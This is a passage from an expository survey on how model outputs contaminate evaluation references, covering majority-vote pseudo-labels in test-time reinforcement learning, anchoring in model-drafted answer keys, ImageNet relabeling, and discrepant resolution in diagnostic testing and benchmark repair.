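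A rising average can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through training. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, yet it became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems and newly learned only 0.2%. Most of the gain came from problems it could already sometimes solve. Among the problems that ended badly, the correct answer had won nearly 58% of the early votes but won almost none in the last third of training. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of the problems because its majority answer was usually right at the start.

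### When a majority vote carries information

A majority vote improves on a single answer when the right answer is the most likely one. If each of N independent answers to a yes/no question is right with probability p, and N is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this approaches 1 as N grows, provided that p is above one half. With 25 answers and a p of 0.6, the majority is right 85% of the time. With a p of 0.4, it is right only 15% of the time, and more votes make it worse. On questions with many possible answers, p can be well below one half if the wrong answers are scattered.

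More samples therefore remove the chance variation that comes from a limited number of votes, but not the bias that remains when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two errors in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the bias generally cannot be identified without outside information.

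Scattered errors also make the rewards more accurate than the reference answers. Suppose the right answer is 12, and of ten sampled answers, two are 7, one is 12, and the other seven are all different wrong answers. The vote picks 7, so training reinforces only that wrong answer. But the seven scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the reference is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of their majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. That is not much better than never rewarding anything, which would have been correct about 87% of the time if about 13% of the model's answers were right, as in the test before training.

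Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation of why training works despite such mistakes. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many questions, 256 in their main experiment, and applies the total to the whole model. A question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the adjustments from wrong references point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while those from correct references accumulate.

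They tested this by corrupting correct rewards and measuring the cosine between the resulting adjustment and the proper one, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With 20% of the rewards flipped at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped 20% by a rule based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by that rule, it was negative, so training would have pushed the model the wrong way. Majority voting's errors behaved like the random ones in all five models tested. Voting should do worse where a model has the same misconception about many questions.

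Even so, training with true answers improved the model more. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for only 20 steps, once with majority votes and once with true answers. The accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. They also measured the incorporation bias itself, which is how far the average vote reward exceeded the model's accuracy on the training questions. It grew from 9 to 15 points with votes and stayed at 9 to 10 points with true answers.

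Several remedies limit the model's influence on its own reference. Shafayat and colleagues collected all the votes from the original model before training, which prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed references were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered much less of the useful adjustment. Shafayat and colleagues also stopped training at the right time by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, for which they had true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added outside evidence to the vote. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% when it trained on its own votes alone.

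## Answer keys drafted by the model and corrected by people

A model can shape most of an answer key without casting a vote if it writes the first version of each answer. The hospital that had a physician check its model's proposed codes made its key this way. The work has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer for every item.
2. A reviewer looks at the item together with the draft.
3. The reviewer approves the draft or replaces it.
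4. The evaluators freeze the result as the answer key and score outputs against it, including the drafts.

The corrected answer key is an *assisted reference*, one made by people who saw a model's output while making it. As the draft-and-review formula showed, the drafting model's score depends on how many of its errors the reviewers notice.

Reviewers miss errors partly because of *anchoring*, in which a value they have already seen influences a later judgment. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an uninformative number can shift people's estimates. Anchoring occurs at the second step, before the reviewer has decided anything. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain that people given a suggested label first decide whether it is right and consider the alternatives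 only if it isn't, whereas people without a suggestion have to compare the possible labels. A reviewer can therefore accept a plausible draft before thinking of a better answer.

Once the key is frozen, no one can tell from it which answers the reviewer would have given anyway and which the reviewer merely accepted from the model's draft. Researchers can separate the two only by having other people answer the same items without seeing the drafts.

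### Suggestions to crowdworkers

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports such a comparison, in which 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Crowdworkers marked which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, for example whether the speaker mentioned family and friends as an influence on health decisions. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label went into the key if at least three chose it.

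Each annotator worked under one of four conditions:

- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list with a heading that attributed it to AI.
- For a fourth group, GPT-4's labels were already highlighted on the answer form.

The suggestions changed the key a lot. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave, by how many of the five had to agree. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

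| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both kinds of key. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model gave. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4's mean F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. When they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

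The increase varied widely between labels. GPT-4 scored 0.81 on discussion of the post-pandemic future with either key, but its score on health education and support from community organizations rose from 0.20 to 0.76. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted annotators found only 4 excerpts in which a speaker had based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. When annotators could see GPT-4's list, they found 19, and the motive tied for second most common.

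Carelessness does not seem to explain this. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in test questions on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, and the failure rate, 11.6% overall, did not differ significantly between conditions. Annotators given suggestions also spent longer on each excerpt, averaging 66 to 91 seconds compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

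Part of the 0.32 gain may be deserved. The labels are subjective, and crowdworkers in a preliminary exercise showed only low to medium agreement. A person considering 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion may remind them of it. GPT-4's score of 0.47 may therefore be too low, and 0.79 is probably too high. The experiment establishes only how far the suggestions moved the key. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may also be easier to influence than specialists.

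### Suggestions to experts

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four experts in international policy assigned one or more of 20 topics to each paragraph in transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labeled one transcript unaided and another that GPT-4 had already labeled, checking and correcting its labels. Each of the four transcripts went to one expert with GPT-4's labels and to another without them.

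The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its assignments. Against the unaided annotations, 44.0% of GPT-4's assignments were correct, and it found 57.7% of the topics the experts had assigned. Against the assisted annotations, those figures were 71.4% and 79.5%.

All four experts agreed with the model more when they could see its answers, but by very different amounts:

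| Expert | Kappa without suggestions | Kappa with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50.2% | 68.9% |
| A2 | 36.6% | 70.7% |
| A3 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| A4 | 29.0% | 84.4% |

Some of this variation must come from the transcripts, since no expert annotated the same one twice. Choi and colleagues report a very small p-value for the overall difference, but they calculated it by treating about 176 paragraphs in each condition as separate observations, even though the paragraphs came from only four people and four transcripts. The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the effect's size for experts in general is not well established.

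Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts worked faster with suggestions, covering 225 words per minute compared with 96 without. These figures exclude one expert who was interrupted. Speed is the main attraction of model drafts, and here it came with much closer agreement with the model. The experiment cannot show how much of the time saved would have been spent finding errors.

Omissions from a draft are harder to notice than wrong entries, because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. An earlier stage of the study illustrates this. Before assigning topics, the four experts had to decide which ones to use. Two started from a list of 22 that GPT-4 had proposed, and two started from nothing. The pair with the list mostly merged and deleted entries and ended with 12 topics, while the other pair produced 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those, including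 policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. These five were less common in the transcripts than most topics, but the experts firmly defended including policing and surveillance.

### Two parsers and three keys

Neither experiment can show whether the suggestions favored the model that made them or models in general. Berzak and colleagues could separate these effects because they built three answer keys for the same sentences. They used two parsers, Turbo and RBG. For each word in a sentence, a parser identifies the word's head, which is the word it depends on, and the relation between the two, such as subject or object. A parser's score is the share of words for which it gets both right.

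The material was 360 sentences, with 6,979 words and punctuation marks, from essays by learners of English. Five students with training in linguistics did the work, after two months of preparation and five months on a related project. For each sentence, the researchers assigned their roles at random:

1. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed the result.
2. A third student reviewed Turbo's analysis of the sentence.
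3. A fourth reviewed RBG's analysis.
4. The fifth later judged the places where the three keys differed.

Reviewers checked all three keys without knowing whether a person or a program had written the draft. Each word carried a mark that they had to delete to approve its analysis, so they could not approve one by ignoring it.

| Key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.29% | 82.05% |
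| Turbo's drafts, reviewed | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG's drafts, reviewed | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The parsers scored an average of 6.35 points higher on keys made from their own drafts than on the human-made key, and 2.47 points higher on keys made from each other's drafts. The smaller gain arises when the two parsers give the same analysis, the human annotator gives another, and the reviewer keeps the parsers' version. It measures how far a machine-drafted key shifts toward parsers in general. The remaining 3.88 points measure the advantage of having produced the draft, and only this part distorts a comparison between the two parsers.

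Language models probably share tendencies in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's mean F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's unreviewed labels and 0.44 against the labels of unassisted people. A key drafted by one model can therefore raise a competing model's score.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the share of errors the reviewers caught. According to the human-made key, Turbo was wrong on 17.7% of the words, but the students who reviewed its drafts changed only 10.8%. If the human-made key were perfect and the reviewers changed nothing that was right, they caught 61% of Turbo's errors. For RBG the figure is 68%. Neither assumption holds exactly, since some apparent errors are probably defensible analyses or mistakes in the human-made key.

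The fifth student ranked the competing analyses without knowing where they came from, and preferred the one from the human-made key in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. Five of the six preferences were statistically significant. So the corrected drafts gave high scores but were a somewhat worse key.

Berzak and colleagues also examined drafts that reviewers had approved even though they differed from the human-made key. When only the drafting parser had produced the analysis, judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had produced it, judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time. Most of the advantage a parser gets from writing the drafts thus seems to come from uncaught errors, while much of the gain both parsers shared involves analyses that judges found about as good as the human ones. However, the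 judges had trained and worked with the annotators, so they may have favored conventions the group had developed together.

These results led Berzak and colleagues to propose a compromise in which people review the analyses that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. This would remove most of the advantage a single parser gets from drafting the answers, but parsers as a group would still benefit.

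### When a draft improves the key

Older evidence also favors correcting drafts. The Penn Treebank is a large collection of English text with grammatical annotations, and in 1993 its developers tested both methods on the simpler task of tagging each word as a noun, verb and so on. According to Berzak and colleagues, they found that correcting a program's tags was much faster than tagging from scratch and produced more consistent, higher-quality results. Treebank projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages then adopted the correction method.

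A difference in design may explain why the two studies disagree about quality. The 1993 test compared a program's tags, corrected by a person, with tags that a person had written and nobody had reviewed, so the corrected tags had effectively been through two passes and the others one. Berzak and colleagues gave the human annotations a second pass too, and the advantage of starting from a program's output disappeared. The tasks and the annotators' experience also differed, so other explanations are possible.

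Beck and colleagues provide newer evidence that people can resist suggestions. They asked 21 students to sort German tweets about Covid-19 measures into four categories: unrelated, neutral comment, support and opposition. One group saw no suggestions. Another saw suggested labels from a model trained on 200 tweets that experts had labeled, and a third saw suggested labels from a model that also learned from each student's own answers. The researchers excluded one student who accepted nearly every suggestion in less than a second per tweet.

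The other students often overruled the model. Those given suggestions from the fixed model accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, so they did not become less critical as they got used to it. They made many sensible corrections, such as when the model mistook a tweet about a celebrity's protective suit for a comment on government policy. Beck and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found no measurable bias when experts worked with suggestions.

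A steady acceptance rate does not show how many of the model's errors the students caught, however. The model was right on 68% of tweets held out from training, and the students rejected about 28% of its suggestions. If the model did equally well on the tweets they labeled, about 32% of its suggestions were wrong, so the students caught at most 88% of the errors, and fewer if they also rejected some correct suggestions. Nobody else labeled these tweets, so the actual share is unknown.

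The study's accuracy figures come from 60 control tweets with expert labels. Students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of them, and students with the fixed model's suggestions matched on 91%. But 97% of the suggestions on these tweets matched the expert label, probably because the tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers used to build the model. The comparison shows that good suggestions help untrained annotators, but it included too few bad suggestions to show whether the students would have caught them.

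An independent key would also have been the worse choice for these control tweets. The suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97% of the tweets. They would have matched the unassisted students' labels on 68% to 74%, because those students made so many errors, and the assisted students' labels on 88% to 94%. The second range is still too low because the assisted students replaced some correct suggestions. When the model is much better than the available annotators, an assisted reference can give the more accurate score, but an evaluator who does not know the model's accuracy cannot tell whether this is the case.

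### Why agreement between annotators is no defense

Evaluators often report how well annotators agreed to show that a key is good. Agreement is useful evidence if the annotators worked independently, but if they all saw the same draft, they may agree because they left the same errors in place.

Suppose two physicians separately review the hospital model's answers to the yes/no question about diabetes. The model is right on a share a of the letters. Each physician leaves every right draft alone and catches a share d of the wrong ones, independently of the other. They agree on all the right drafts, and on a wrong draft they agree if both catch it or both miss it:

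agreement between reviewers = a + (1 − a) × [d² + (1 − d)²]

With a model that is right 80% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Catch rate of each physician | Agreement between the physicians | Share of each physician's answers that is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 90.4% | 92% |
| 20% | 93.6% | 84% |
| 0% | 100% | 80% |

Physicians who catch only 20% of the errors agree more often than physicians who catch 60%, and physicians who approve everything always agree. For comparison, two physicians who are each right 95% of the time without seeing a draft would agree on 90.5% of the letters if their errors were unrelated. Agreement can therefore be high whether physicians review the drafts very well or not at all. Reviewers also tend to miss the same subtle errors, which raises their agreement further.

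Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help either, since a majority vote is less accurate than a single reviewer when each reviewer is usually wrong. If each of five people independently catches 40% of the wrong drafts, the majority catches only 32%. A three-of-five rule like the one Schroeder and colleagues used may therefore not remove the influence of the suggestions.

Agreement also rose in the experiments. In the Penn Treebank test, annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the same program's output. Among Beck and colleagues' students, agreement on the control tweets, corrected for chance, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.78 with suggestions from the fixed model. In that case the higher agreement did reflect better labels, because nearly all the suggestions were right, but no one could have known this from the agreement figure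 alone.

A review can also improve agreement without a shared draft. Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each review one of those versions. Agreement on word tags rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, and agreement on the grammatical analysis from 88.3% to 90.3%. Since the two versions had no common source, the rise is better evidence that the reviewers had removed mistakes. Researchers also use agreement between people to estimate the best score a program can reach, so a shared draft can inflate that estimate as well.

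### Translations that people edited

Anchoring is harder to recognize in translation because a sentence can have many good translations. As Amazon's edited translations showed, an editor may keep much of a draft's wording, and measures of overlap then favor the system that wrote the draft, even if the editor has corrected every mistake.

Such edits can still contain useful information. Dhaipule and colleagues describe them as typically worse than the newer model's output on most aspects of quality, but better on a few. Training the newer model to imitate the edited English-to-Hindi translations raised the share of segments that passed all seven automated quality checks by only 1.8 points. Training it instead to learn from the difference between draft and edit, without copying either, raised the share by 14.9 points. Professional translators who checked a subset found a similar gain of 13.8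 points. The editors had evidently corrected real faults, mostly of style and fluency, although the edited text was otherwise a poor example to imitate.

The damage also depends on how the evaluator compares a translation with the reference. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) examined metrics that learn from human ratings of translations. As a stand-in for edited references, it used machine translations from a 2021 competition, choosing those in which no professional annotator had marked an error. As the title indicates, the trained metrics learned to cope with such references. This is encouraging about borrowed wording, but it doesn't show what happens when an editor overlooks a mistranslation, because the references were chosen for having no marked errors.

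### Relabeling ImageNet

The widely used image collection ImageNet shows how much labels can depend on the way a model's suggestions are presented to reviewers. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. The original labels were also approved suggestions, but from a search engine. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether that class was present. An annotator can approve "passenger car" for a photograph of a school bus this way, because the better label isn't offered.

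Asking people to choose from all 1,000 classes is impractical. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) therefore collected a short list of candidate labels for each of 10,000 images and asked annotators to pick one for every distinct object. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, drew up such lists for the whole validation set and produced new labels called ReaL:

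1. Six image classifiers proposed classes for each image, and the original label joined the list. The average list had 7.4 candidates.
2. If all six models agreed with the original label, it stayed without any human check. This settled 25,111 images.
3. For the other 24,889, five people judged each candidate as present, absent or uncertain.
4. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to the more reliable people.

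Agreement among the six models confirms about half of the original labels in this key, and on the remaining images the models largely determine which classes a person can approve. If another classifier correctly names a class that is not on the list, it loses the point, much as a new search engine does when it finds a relevant document outside the pool. Beyer and colleagues used 256 expert-labeled images to estimate that the lists contained 97.1% of the right labels. But the experts had chosen from the proposals of a larger group of 19 models, so the estimate could not count a class as missing if none of the 19 had proposed it.

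If incorporation were strong, the six models should gain more from the new labels than other models that had been about equally accurate on the old ones. The published scores allow a rough check:

| Model | Did it propose labels? | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, ReaL labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | yes | 85.40% | 89.02% | 3.62 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | no | 85.40% | 89.11% | 3.71 |
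| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, with extra training data | yes | 82.65% | 88.19% | 5.54 |
| Assemble ResNet-50 | no | 82.76% | 87.82% | 5.06 |
| NASNet-A Large | no | 82.60% | 87.56% | 4.96 |

The first pair shows no advantage for the model that proposed labels, and the other three suggest an advantage of about half a point. Both comparisons are confounded, because the larger ResNeXt is closely related to one of the six proposers and the smaller one had more training data than the two models below it. Still, the effect looks far smaller than the one Berzak and colleagues found for parsers. This makes sense because the annotators saw several candidates from different models at once and had to judge each of them, so no single model's answer would stand by default.

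Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the whole validation set again. They describe the work as starting from scratch, which here means without relying on the old labels, though they did use models. Seven annotators whom they had trained themselves drew boxes around the objects in each image and could use any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators also saw up to five suggested boxes from an object detector and the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. They could ignore these predictions and were not told which model had made them, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced the annotators.

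The two efforts produced quite different keys. Volkov and colleagues' version, ReImageNet, gives more than one label to 33.3% of images, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. They attribute the higher share to their initial attempt to label every visible object. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the two keys and found that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet. For 86% of images, the keys give the same verdict on whether the original label is right. These figures imply that the original label is wrong under both keys for only about 6% of images, so fewer than half of the errors identified using ReaL are also errors according to ReImageNet. Differences in instructions and in the annotators' knowledge probably account for much of the disagreement, and the comparison cannot isolate the influence of the models' suggestions.

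ReImageNet also changes the scores of some kinds of model much more than others. Language models that accept images gained 5 to 6 points, with GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. Image-text models similar to OpenCLIP gained 2 to 3 points, and classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that depend less on such labels are more sensitive to errors in them. This is plausible, because a classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the peculiarities of its labeling and be marked correct for repeating them. Beyer and colleagues had already found signs of this in images of desktop computers, which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Picking any correct label at random would match the original ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time.

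Anchoring could also have contributed to the gains. In a second pass, still under way, the annotators see predictions from image-reading language models instead of OpenCLIP's, and models of that kind gained the most. To separate the effect of better labels from that of the suggestions, researchers would need a sample of images labeled under the same instructions by people who had seen no predictions.

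## Answer keys rechecked or filtered where the model disagrees

Relabeling a whole collection, as Volkov and colleagues did with ImageNet, takes a lot of work. Evaluators who suspect errors in an answer key often recheck only the answers that a model disputes. If a good model and the key give the same answer, that answer is probably right, and if they differ, at least one of them is wrong. Medical researchers call this shortcut *discrepant resolution*, or discrepant analysis. It has four steps:

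1. The evaluators compare the model's outputs with the original key.
2. They leave the key alone on the *concordant* items, where the two agree.
3. An expert or a more reliable test rechecks the *discordant* items, where they differ, and corrects the key if it is wrong.
4. The evaluators score the same outputs against the revised key.

Rechecking an answer key only where the model disagrees with it can catch errors that lowered the model's score, but it misses errors that the model repeated.

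### A perfect recheck of 1,000 items

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The model is right on 85% of them and the key on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and on 5 of those they give the same wrong option by chance.

| Model | Original key | Items | Match before the recheck | Match after a perfect recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 765 | yes | yes |
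| right | wrong | 85 | no | yes |
| wrong | right | 135 | no | no |
| wrong | wrong, different option | 10 | no | no |
| wrong | wrong, same option | 5 | yes | yes |

The model's answers match the original key on 770 of 1,000 items, or 77.0%. The rechecker, who never makes a mistake, reviews the other 230 and corrects the key on 95 of them. On 85 of those 95, the corrected key matches the model's answer, so agreement rises to 85.5%.

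The model now gets credit for every right answer, plus the 5 wrong answers that the key shares. If *s* is the share of all items on which the model and the original key make the same error, then after a perfect recheck

agreement = a + s

The remaining bias is exactly *s*, here half a percentage point, whereas the original key understated the model's accuracy by 8 points.

The recheck works less well when the model and the key share more errors, perhaps because the model learned from the same sources as the key's writers. Suppose the key still has 100 errors, but the model repeats 50 of them and is right on the other 50 items. Agreement with the original key is then 85.0%, which happens to equal the model's accuracy. A perfect recheck raises agreement to 90.0%. Every correction is justified, but the recheck removes only the errors that lowered the model's score and leaves the ones that raised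 it.

If *m* is the share of items on which the model is right and the key is wrong, the original score is off by *s* − *m* and the revised score by *s*, so the recheck brings the score closer to the truth only if *m* is more than twice *s*. In the first example, *m* is 17 times *s*, and in the second they are equal.

Evaluators cannot tell from the recheck which case applies. In the second example, they see 85.0% agreement, find 50 key errors among the 150 items where the model and the key disagree, and arrive at a corrected score of 90.0%. They would see the same figures if the model were 90% right, the key were 95% right, and the two had no errors in common.

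A perfect recheck of the discordant items does show whether the model or the key is more accurate, and by how much. On concordant items the two are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the discordant items. In the first example, the rechecker sides with the key on 135 items and with the model on 85, so the key was right on 50 more items, or 5% of the total.

### When the rechecker makes mistakes

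Real recheckers also misjudge some items. They may favor the model if they know that its answer differs from the key on every item they review, and anchoring can add to this bias if they see the answer. Suppose the rechecker wrongly sides with the model on 20% of the 135 items where only the key was right. In the first example, this adds 27 undeserved matches and raises agreement from 85.5% to 88.2%.

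Mistakes in the key's favor lower the score. If the rechecker also wrongly upheld the key on 20% of the 85 items where only the model was right, agreement would be 86.5%. The two kinds of mistake do not cancel out, because there are more items where only the key was right. For a model more accurate than the key, the same error rates would lower the score on balance.

The FDA points out that even settling the disputed cases by coin flip would raise agreement. In the first example, flipping a coin to choose between the model's answer and the key's would settle about 115 of the 230 disputed items in the model's favor. Agreement would rise to 88.5%, but the key's accuracy would fall from 90% to 87.5%.

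A second model that is also right on 85% of the questions, with errors unrelated to those in the revised key, would not benefit in the same way:

| How the evaluators revised the key | Share of the key that is right | Score of the model used for the recheck | Score of the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect recheck, 5 shared errors | 99.5% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| Perfect recheck, 50 shared errors | 95.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
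| 5 shared errors, 20% of the 135 items wrongly given to the model | 96.8% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| 5 shared errors, coin flips | 87.5% | 88.5% | 75.0% |

The first three keys are cleaner than the original, but the second and third still give a misleading comparison between the two models.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The medical debate about discrepant resolution was mostly about tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories used to diagnose it by growing the bacterium in cell culture, which misses many infections. Newer tests copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. With culture as the reference, an infection that only the newer test found would count as a false positive.

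Because giving everyone several more tests was expensive, most investigators gave them only to people who were positive on the new test and negative on culture, and reclassified those whose infection was confirmed.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70% of infections and never gives a false alarm. The new test detects 90%, but is also positive in 2% of uninfected people. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 45 people are positive on the new test and negative on culture, and 27 of them are infected. A perfect recheck of those 45 gives the following results:

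| Measure of the new test | True value | Against culture alone | After the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Specificity | 98% | 95.2% | 98.0% |

The recheck corrects the specificity but inflates the sensitivity. It adds the 27 infections that culture missed and the new test found, but not the 3 that both missed, because people negative on both tests were not retested.

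In 1996, the statistician Alula Hadgu criticized the method as biased because the results of the test being evaluated determined who received further tests. Green, Black and Johnson argued in a 1998 reply that the bias in specificity was small under conditions appropriate for evaluating a chlamydia test of the new kind against culture. The example is consistent with both positions. Hadgu's objection to the procedure holds, but using culture alone would have understated specificity by nearly 3 points.

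The defense is weaker when the confirming test works the same way as the new one, because both may react to the same traces of genetic material. If the confirming test also came back positive for half of the new test's 18 false positives, the new test's apparent specificity would rise to 99.0% and its apparent sensitivity to 93.4%. The same risk arises when one language model is used to decide whether another model's answer or the answer key is correct, because the two models may make the same errors.

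In *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001) still said that this selective confirmation may have biased the published sensitivities and specificities. They estimated the tests' relative accuracy in men without symptoms, since relative measures are less prone to bias when only some people receive the additional tests.

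### The FDA's rule

The FDA sided with the critics. It held a joint meeting of its advisory panels on the question in 1998, issued draft guidance in 2003 and published the final version in 2007. In the final version, the agency tells manufacturers not to use results altered by discrepant resolution to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement. It calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. Manufacturers may retest the discordant cases and report the results, but they should keep the original table and calculate agreement from it.

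The guidance demonstrates the problem with an invented example of 220 people whose true condition is known. The new test and the older comparison test agree on 211 of them and disagree on 9. In a perfect recheck of those 9, the new test is right on 8, so apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. But the new test is right on only 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%. The difference is the 7 people on whom both tests were wrong, 6 with the condition and 1 without it.

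The bias is much larger for the people who are ill. Calculating sensitivity from the revised table, which the guidance warns against, gives 45 out of 46, or 97.8%, while the true figure is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%. The overall error of about 3 points therefore hides an error of more than 11 points in this smaller group. The same could happen with an AI system that looks for something rare, such as a dangerous drug interaction, if the system and the key tend to miss the same cases.

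In its guidance, the FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires rechecking cases against a true reference standard, including at least some cases where the two tests agree. Rechecking only the cases where they disagree can show which test is right more often, but the FDA warns against generalizing the difference to another population.

Later studies differ in how they handle disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) describes a test for bacteria and yeast in joint fluid. The investigators ran additional tests on discordant specimens but did not use the findings to recalculate the published performance figures. The FDA recommends this practice.

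*Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a 2021 study of a rapid chlamydia test in Fiji, still used discrepant resolution. When the new test disagreed with an established one, the investigators ran a third test and took the majority result as the reference. The new test's result counted toward that majority, but the first two results cancelled each other out, so the third test alone determined the reference in every disputed case. The investigators did not run the third test when the first two agreed.

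### A word-sense benchmark rechecked with GPT-5.5

AI researchers now use the same shortcut to repair benchmarks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) presents lexEN, a corrected test of whether a system can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. The system chooses from the senses listed in WordNet, a large dictionary database. For example, the original label for *study* in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" was a detailed inspection, but all three reviewers chose the written report.

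The source was a set of 4,917 items whose labels other researchers had already corrected in 2022. Philippov and colleagues considered it too expensive to have professional lexicographers review everything, so models chose the items:

1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item. An item went to review if at least six of them disputed its label. Two other systems helped to grade how suspicious the disagreement was.
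2. This flagged 363 items. Three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, without seeing the old label or which sense a model had preferred.
3. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the label. If all three differed, or at least two found the item unanswerable, it left the benchmark.

The review changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and removed 56 items. The other 4,554 items kept their old labels without review. Lowering the threshold for review to disagreement by five of the eight variants would have added 59 items, and lowering it to one variant would have produced a pool of 867.

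The lexicographers' judgments were not completely independent of the models. To make long lists of senses easier to navigate, the interface highlighted those that were plausible according to the earlier annotation or the automated systems. The lexicographers were told that a highlight was not a hint, and they did not know its source. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights may still have anchored their judgments.

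To separate the effect of the new labels from that of the removed items, the study scored each system's answers against both sets of labels on the same 4,861 items:

| System | Old labels | lexEN labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 95.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.9% | 95.2% | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 94.9% | +2.8 |
| ConSeC, an older specialized system | 84.2% | 84.9% | +0.7 |
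| BEM, an older specialized system | 79.3% | 79.7% | +0.4 |

GPT-5.5 gained a point on 190 of the 211 items whose labels changed and lost a point on 5. Philippov and colleagues present this as evidence of real corrections, with a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁵⁰. But that p-value comes from testing whether gains and losses were equally likely, and the way items were selected had already made gains more likely. A label could change only if at least six of the eight GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with it, so GPT-5.5 was already marked wrong on almost all of these items and had few points to lose. ConSeC, which had much less influence on the selection, gained 113 points and lost 79.

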